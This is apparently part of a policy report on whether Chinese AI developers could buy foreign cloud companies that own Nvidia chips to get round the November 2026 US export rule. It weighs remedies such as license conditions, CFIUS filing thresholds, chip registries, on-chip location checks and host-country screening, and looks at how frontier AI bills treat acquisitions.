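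Price alone would not have stopped the largest firms from buying a cloud company. Garcia Herrero reports that 15 Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion, or 64 percent, of a loan to ByteDance, which implies a total of almost $30 billion. Thailand has approved a $24.8 billion project to add servers for ByteDance's TikTok, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. ByteDance could probably have afforded a cloud company with 10,000 H100s many times over, but it seems to have preferred renting and building.

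A takeover has the advantage that the buyer does not depend on a new delivery of chips. The purchase itself also probably breaks no export rule, whereas a smuggler commits a crime with the first shipment.

### Whether the November rule makes buying more attractive

Controls on one route tend to push buyers toward another. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* described remote access as "a path of least resistance" for firms that could not import chips. Smugglers have adapted quickly too. Morrison Foerster notes that a Californian company whose operators now face smuggling charges was formed 20 days after BIS began requiring licenses for the chips involved.

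The November 2026 rule could affect acquisitions in the same way. If a developer can no longer rent chips abroad or order them for countries such as Malaysia without a license, a company that already has chips should become more valuable to that developer.

The first part of this is already happening, because lenders and suppliers have become reluctant to serve Chinese customers. According to AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), lenders are questioning whether the cloud company PaleBlueDot needs a license for a South Korean site that would serve the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026) says banks have also paused a $480 million loan for chips that ByteDance would use. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since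 the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

Some Chinese developers could afford to bid for compute that they can no longer rent. In *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026), Yang, a journalist at The Information, discusses why DeepSeek and Moonshot have more money than compute to spend it on.

Owners may also become more willing to sell. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. American private equity firms own four of Southeast Asia's ten largest data center operators and are considering selling all four, according to Garcia Herrero, who expects buyers to reassess the risks. Large operators like these often rent out space and own few chips themselves. But if the price of chip-owning companies also fell, the $500 million takeover would become more realistic.

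The main weakness in the argument is that the rule also applies to owners, so a law-abiding developer gains almost nothing by buying the company. A developer that can get a license can rent the chips instead, and without a license it isn't allowed to use them on a large scale even if it owns them.

An independent provider has good reason to refuse a developer that intends to break the rule, since BIS could cut off the provider's supply of new chips. A subsidiary of the developer would follow its parent's instructions, and it could not freely order new chips anyway. The developer might accept losing the whole company it bought, at a cost of about $13 per chip-hour in the example, because it could not rent the same chips at any price.

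ByteDance is an unlikely buyer of this kind. In November it was in talks to spend about $500 million more on Microsoft's cloud, mostly to use OpenAI's models. A deliberate violation would put that business at risk. A developer with little foreign business, or one with strong state support, would have less to lose.

Even for these developers, a takeover competes with several other substitutes:

- **Computing in the United States.** Chinese companies may still rent there, and Nanos and colleagues point out that building there is legal too.
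- **Domestic chips.** Chen (2026), in *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker*, reports that ByteDance plans to buy at least 50,000 chips for running models from the Shanghai company Iluvatar CoreX. Garcia Herrero puts the performance of two leading Chinese chips at 55 to 75 percent below the H100's, so replacing 10,000 H100s would take about 22,000 to 40,000 of them.
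- **Custom chips.** ByteDance is also in advanced talks to buy data center chips from Taiwan's MediaTek, according to TechNode's *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek's custom AI chips for data centers* (2026).
- **Smuggling.** It remains illegal, but a developer that is already willing to break the November rule may find it cheaper than a takeover.

Banks and landlords are also starting to ask questions that would complicate a takeover. Manoj Purush, a lawyer at Reed Smith in Singapore, told Reuters that lenders may demand proof of a US license before they release money for chips. He added that data center operators may require customers to report changes in ownership. A cloud company that rents its building could then have to tell its landlord about a Chinese takeover even if no government required it to.

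There is no clear evidence yet of a shift toward acquisitions. A limited search of news reports from 2025 and 2026 found no bid by a restricted Chinese firm for a foreign cloud company that owned AI chips, though private talks or a purchase through a nominee might not have appeared in the news. The lack of bids before the rule fits the view that renting made takeovers unnecessary. Much less can be concluded from the lack of bids since then, because a takeover takes months to arrange and the rule took effect only on November 19. Existing providers also have until February 17, 2027, to get a license, so many Chinese developers haven't yet lost the chips they rent.

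## Proposals for closing the acquisition route

Most published proposals for tightening chip controls would not stop a Chinese developer from buying a Malaysian company that already owns its chips. Congress has concentrated on smuggling, and one of its main remedies would require chips to verify their location. That would not flag an acquisition, because the chips stay in their authorized location when the company is sold. A US rule that treats the takeover as a transfer of the chips would do more, as would a Malaysian law that requires the buyer to get approval before closing.

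The table applies seven remedies to one takeover. A Malaysian operator bought 12,000 H100s in 2025, when it had a Malaysian parent and needed no license. A Chinese developer now openly buys all of the operator's shares and plans to use the chips for its own training run instead of renting them to banks. "Inferred" marks a remedy drawn from gaps in existing law rather than from a published proposal.

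| Remedy | Origin | Premise it attacks | Would it have stopped the takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| License conditions on changes of owner | Inferred | 1 (chip controls ignore ownership) | No, because the chips came without a license |
| Treating the sale as a transfer | Inferred | 1 | Yes on paper, if the seller fears US penalties |
| Mandatory CFIUS filing above a compute threshold | Inferred | 2 (no other law reliably reviews the sale) | No, because the company is not American |
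| A broader ownership test | Partly published | 1 and 2 | Not by itself |
| A registry of large chip holdings | Published, but mostly without changes of owner | 2 | No, but it could have revealed the deal |
| Location checks built into chips | Published, as a bill | None, since it targets smuggling | No |
| Screening coordinated with host countries | Partly published | 2 | Yes, if Malaysia reviewed the deal before closing |

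### Conditions in export licenses

Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to most Malaysian operators. BIS could make each license conditional on the operator giving notice or getting approval before its owner changes. CFIUS already puts similar terms in some mitigation agreements. The condition would also have to cover indirect sales, because the sale of a Singapore holding company can transfer control of its Malaysian subsidiary without any sale of the subsidiary's own shares.

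It would also have to bind the right people. The supplier usually holds the license, the operator is only the named end user, and the shareholders who might sell are not parties to it. BIS could ask the operator to sign an undertaking before the chips ship. The supplier could then end repairs and software support if the operator broke the undertaking.

None of this would affect the 12,000 chips that arrived in 2025. BIS could partly fix that by making the operator's next license depend on an undertaking that covers its whole fleet. Most cloud companies need newer chips to keep their customers, so most would eventually have to sign. But an operator that had stopped buying chips would never need to sign, and its existing fleet could be enough for an acquirer that wanted to do a single training run.

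Lenders would have the strongest objection. A bank lends against chips because it can sell them, or the company that owns them, after a default. If that sale needs American approval, the chips are worth less as security, and borrowing becomes more expensive for every Malaysian operator, including the great majority that would never sell to a Chinese buyer. BIS could reduce this cost by requiring only notice for most sales, and approval when the buyer has Chinese owners.

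### Counting the sale as a transfer

BIS could instead declare that chips have a new end user whenever their operator comes under an ultimate parent headquartered in China. It could try to do this by publishing an interpretation of the existing definition, but amending the regulations would give companies fairer warning.

Because the chips remain under US jurisdiction after export, this rule would cover hardware that arrived years ago. In the Malaysian case, someone would need a license before the deal closed. If the parties closed without one, the purchase itself would be a violation, and BIS wouldn't need to find out what the chips were computing.

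The rule could also deter the sellers, their bankers and their lawyers, who would risk taking part in an illegal transfer. Many of them do business in dollars or with American companies, so a developer that didn't care about US penalties might still find nobody willing to sell. However, BIS cannot stop a Malaysian company from registering a new shareholder, and a seller without American business could go ahead.

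Malaysia could reasonably object that the United States would be deciding whether a Malaysian citizen may sell a Malaysian company, because of chips that the company bought legally. The operator could also argue that Congress let BIS control transfers of items, and that selling shares in a company does not transfer the items it owns. Congress could settle that argument by amending the Export Control Reform Act to cover changes of control.

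Limiting the rule to Chinese parents would mean BIS did not have to be involved in sales to buyers such as a Japanese pension fund. But a Chinese buyer might avoid the rule by using a nominee or taking only a 45 percent stake, because the operator might then not have a Chinese ultimate parent.

### Mandatory CFIUS filing above a compute threshold

A private Chinese buyer of a Virginia cloud company may not have to tell CFIUS about the deal. Treasury could change this by requiring a filing whenever a foreign buyer takes control of a US company with more than a certain amount of computing power. The 2018 law on CFIUS appears to allow such a rule, because it lets the committee require filings for types of deals whose harm would be hard to repair after closing.

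The threshold is the difficult part. BIS's figure of 12 million TPP looks convenient, but little more than four racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips exceed it, and a carmaker or a hospital group might own that many. A better threshold would depend on what the chips could train. Using the same assumptions as before (90 days at 40 percent of maximum speed), these are the fleets needed to reach two common legal thresholds for AI models:

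| Operations in 90 days | H100s needed | TPP | Racks of GB300 | Would it cover a company with 12,000 H100s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (EU AI Act) | 3,200 | 51 million | 18 | Yes |
| 10^26 (SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act) | 32,000 | 510 million | 180 | No |

The lower threshold is safer. It would probably produce few extra filings, since there are only dozens of sizable specialized cloud companies, compared with the 347 notices and declarations CFIUS received in 2025. Treasury would have to count a buyer's acquisitions together. Otherwise, a developer could acquire several companies just below the threshold.

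Cloud companies would object that they depend on foreign capital and that a month's delay can lose them a site or a customer. The objection is strongest for minority stakes. If Treasury made every large chip owner a TID US business, a foreign fund's investment would become reviewable even if it bought only 4 percent of the shares and a board observer seat. Treasury could avoid this by requiring filings only for purchases of control.

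If filing were mandatory, CFIUS could fine both buyer and seller up to the value of the deal for closing without filing. Treasury could apply the same requirement to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, which would restore the requirement that lapsed when BIS removed its control on model weights.

A buyer could still build a new data center, use an American nominee, or buy only the Malaysian branch of an American company. CFIUS has no authority over the sale of the Malaysian operator, whatever the threshold.

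### A broader ownership test

Any rule about Chinese owners must define who counts as an owner. The suspended Affiliates Rule applies from 50 percent ownership. In a draft federal AI statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball, control includes holding 25 percent of the voting interests or the right to appoint most of the governing body. Ball wrote this definition for rules on AI developers, but BIS could use it too.

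Neither percentage would have covered Alibaba's link to Megaspeed, which consisted of prepayments and a pledge. BIS could also count a creditor as an owner, but only if it both holds security over most of a company's chips and uses most of their computing power, because counting every secured lender would be much too broad. A developer could avoid this test by splitting the two roles between companies that look independent, so BIS would also need to add together the interests of companies that act in concert.

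Finding a company's real owner is harder than defining what counts as one, and the United States recently gave up a source of evidence. In August 2026 the Treasury's financial crimes office, FinCEN, permanently ended ownership reporting by US companies and said it would delete the data it already had, according to Newsroom America. Foreign businesses must still report their non-American owners (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Treasury repeals ownership reporting rules for US companies*). A Chinese developer that bought a Virginia cloud company through an American friend's new company would therefore leave no record in FinCEN's database.

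Businesses had complained about the paperwork, but a duty limited to companies with thousands of advanced chips would affect very few of them. Rewards for informants could also help, because a nominee needs money, lawyers and managers, so several people usually know about the arrangement. In May 2026, the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal exports (Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026)). People who report a nominee might not qualify, however, unless the takeover itself was an export violation.

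In the Malaysian case, the developer buys all the shares in its own name, so any ownership test would identify it. The test would stop the deal only if another law required approval for the purchase.

### A registry of large chip holdings

To cover acquisitions, the international chip registry that Sastry and colleagues proposed would also need to list each chip owner's parent company, large shareholders and secured lenders. The chip owner would have to update its entry before any of these changed.

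The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 would not have covered this takeover even if the operator had been American. As Ansari notes, it applied only to clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, so a company with 12,000 would not have had to report them.

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a different kind of registry. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, this public registry would list large frontier developers, which would have to disclose their beneficial owners. A developer would count as large if it had trained a frontier model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The registry would not include a cloud company that only rents out chips.

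Operators would worry that a chip registry could reveal trade secrets or give thieves or a hostile military a list of targets. These are good reasons to keep the registry confidential but weaker reasons not to have one, since governments already hold similar information about other sensitive sites.

A registry would give officials a name and a date before a sale closes, but they would need some other power to act on that information or block the sale. In the Malaysian case, either Malaysian law or an American license condition would also have to require the operator to report. A buyer using a convincing nominee would appear in the registry as a harmless local investor.

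### Location checks built into chips

The bipartisan *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) has the most support in Congress of the proposed remedies. It would have the Commerce Department set standards for security mechanisms in chips. According to FDD Action (2026), manufacturers would have to add technical measures that detect and prevent smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July, senators planned to include it in the annual defense bill with the AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts (Office of Sen. Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026).

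One way to verify a chip's location is to have a trusted server send it a challenge that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives four milliseconds after the challenge was sent must have come from within 600 kilometers. A server in Singapore could use this method to confirm that a chip was still near Johor and not in China, which is more than 1,500 kilometers away. Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer.

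The acquired chips would pass this test because they would still be in Johor. Location checks would only stop the new owner from moving them to China unnoticed. The checks might even make acquisitions more common, since a developer that could no longer smuggle chips would have more reason to buy a company that already had them.

The measure is still useful against smuggling, which has probably moved far more chips than takeovers have. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that BIS could approve more exports if it could verify where chips went, and that the method does not let governments spy on users. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that attackers could exploit the added mechanism. That risk is lower for a chip that only answers a timing challenge than for one that accepts commands.

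A chip that accepts commands would be much more effective against a takeover, though. Ansari describes a design by Petrie in which small security blocks on a chip count down a usage allowance and check for a valid license. If BIS controlled the licenses, it could refuse to renew them after a hostile purchase, and the chips would stop working without anyone entering the building. This would undermine premise 4, that the buyer could use the chips before a government undid the deal.

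The blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment, which would put wide deployment in the early 2030s. The operator's existing H100s have counters that record how much computing they do, but the new owner would control the software that reads them. Host governments would also have good reason to dislike a device that let the US government switch off their hospitals' and banks' computers during a trade dispute.

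### Screening with host countries

The Malaysian government is better placed than BIS to stop the sale of a Malaysian operator. It could require approval before a sale closes, void a sale that went ahead without approval, and send officials to the site. To do this, it would need a screening law that covers purchases of companies with large chip fleets and purchases of their foreign parents. Japan's 2026 amendment is one model for covering foreign parents.

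Under this law, Malaysia would know who had applied to buy a company, while BIS knows which suppliers shipped chips to Malaysia and has intelligence about Chinese buyers. Coordination would let the two governments combine this information. The 2018 law on CFIUS already provides for information sharing with allied governments. To address this gap, the United States could extend that sharing to Malaysia and other countries with many chips, and agree with them on a common compute threshold.

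Malaysia would want something in return for screening takeovers. China is one of its main trading partners, and the Nexperia dispute showed how quickly Beijing can retaliate after a government acts against a Chinese owner. The United States could require fewer export licenses for countries that screen takeovers, or grant the licenses faster. It can offer this now because the November rule imposed a general license requirement on five countries. BIS could also threaten stricter controls, but a government that adopted screening under threat might not enforce it vigorously.

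An agreement would have to overcome some existing resentment. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for its claim that the five carry a higher risk of diversion. Malaysia, for example, has a large electronics industry and busy trade routes, but these alone do not show that its government tolerates smuggling. BIS could make an agreement easier by publishing its evidence and stating what a country must do to get off the list.

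Screening laws would subject investors to review in markets where they now need none, though a narrow compute threshold would exempt most of them. If Malaysia had adopted such a law before the takeover, the developer would have had to apply and wait, and officials could have refused. It might then have looked for an operator in a country with no screening. Unlike a new US interpretation, screening also requires each country to act separately, and new laws take time to pass.

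### Buyers from the same country

None of these remedies would restrict an American AI developer that bought the Virginia cloud company. The chips would stay in the country, and CFIUS reviews only foreign buyers. Such a purchase is a loophole only if some rule limits what American developers may do with more compute. The main rules for these developers apply above thresholds of training compute and revenue, so a merger matters if a company can use it to stay below a threshold or to shed duties.

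California's SB 53 covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It places extra duties on any "large frontier developer," meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The EU AI Act places its duties for models above 10^25 operations on the provider that puts the model on the European market. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out SB 53 will matter well beyond the state.

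Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act counts the chips a company owns. A developer could double its stock of chips by buying cloud companies, and neither law would treat it differently until it used the chips to train a model above the threshold. The laws therefore can't prevent anyone from accumulating compute, but a developer also can't use a merger to escape them, because operations on acquired chips count toward the threshold like any others.

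When a buyer takes over a whole AI developer, the developer mostly keeps its duties because it is still the company that trained the model. SB 53 may even impose stricter duties after the acquisition, because a startup with $10 million in revenue becomes a large frontier developer once a parent with $1 billion in revenue owns it. In the EU, a provider likewise keeps its duties for a model it continues to sell.

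A company that buys only the weights has not trained anything, so on a literal reading of SB 53 it isn't a frontier developer, even if it runs the model on a large scale. Fine-tuning the model could make it one, since the law counts compute from the original training run together with compute from later modifications. Under the AI Act, the buyer's obligations depend partly on how heavily it modifies the model and whether it sells it in Europe. A buyer that used the weights only for internal research might fall outside both laws.

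*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues for regulating companies instead of models, because developers change their models almost weekly. Regulation would cover a company's research practices and every model it develops, whether for internal or public use. This would also work better for acquisitions, since whatever a regulated company bought would come under the same supervision. But Ball's scheme is voluntary. Developers accept private oversight in exchange for protection from some lawsuits, so a new owner could give up that protection and leave the scheme.

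### The bills before Congress

The July text of the FRONTIER Act addresses changes of ownership only in its provision on emergency orders. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would bind the developer's affiliates and its "successors and assigns." It would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. A company that bought a suspended model therefore could not restart it under a new name, and would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day if it tried.

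The bill's ordinary duties follow ownership less well:

- It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained a frontier model. In its section on state laws, by contrast, it defines an AI developer as one that "trains, or owns" a model. If Congress used the second definition throughout, it would cover a buyer of weights.
- It counts only companies linked "through an intermediary" as affiliates. Read literally, that could leave out a parent that owns the developer directly. SB 53 includes both direct and indirect control.
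- Developers must treat unauthorized access to model weights as a safety incident. A new owner's engineers would have authorization, so they could copy the weights without triggering a report.

Officials could also order an extra assessment of a very large developer after a substantial change to its "operations." That might include a merger, but the bill doesn't specify.

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, one of three main frontier AI bills that *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared on December 4. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The comparison does not mention changes of ownership in any of the three bills, and neither does *Jacobs,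 Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Summaries often leave out clauses on successors, so the full bills may contain some.

The question matters most for the SAFE AI Act, because it would let a government center set limits on the "inputs" to frontier models. If those inputs included compute, American developers would for the first time face a limit they might want to avoid by acquiring a company that owns chips. Regulators could prevent this by counting the chips of all a developer's affiliates toward the limit, including newly acquired ones. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, giving developers time to buy chip owners first.

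Under a licensing law like the MONITOR Act, regulators who approve a model partly because they trust its developer's security also need to decide whether the approval remains valid when someone else buys the developer.

### What competition review can consider

In the United States, merger control is the main review that applies to both domestic and foreign buyers. The parties to a large merger have to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and usually wait 30 days before closing. The agencies can then ask a court to block the deal if it may substantially reduce competition.

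Compute can matter in a merger case when rivals depend on it. If an AI developer bought CoreWeave, for instance, it could refuse to rent chips to competing developers. The Federal Trade Commission made a similar argument in 2021 when it sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors use. Nvidia dropped the deal two months later. An agency could also accept a merger on the condition that the company keep serving its rivals, which would leave fewer chips for the new owner's training.

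However, a purchase can be large enough to matter for AI safety but far too small to threaten competition. A company with enough H100s to match Grok 4's training compute in 90 days would own less than 1 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. American competition agencies also cannot block a merger on the grounds that the buyer has poor security or might train a dangerous model. British ministers have more power under the National Security and Investment Act, which is separate from merger control and lets them review purchases on security grounds even when the buyer is British.

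Merger filings could still help CFIUS find foreign buyers. A Chinese developer buying the Virginia cloud company for $1 billion would normally have to make a merger filing and wait before closing, even if it did not have to notify CFIUS. The Justice Department receives these filings and sits on CFIUS, but confidentiality rules limit what it can share. Congress could let the antitrust agencies alert CFIUS whenever a foreign buyer reports the purchase of a company with a large chip fleet.
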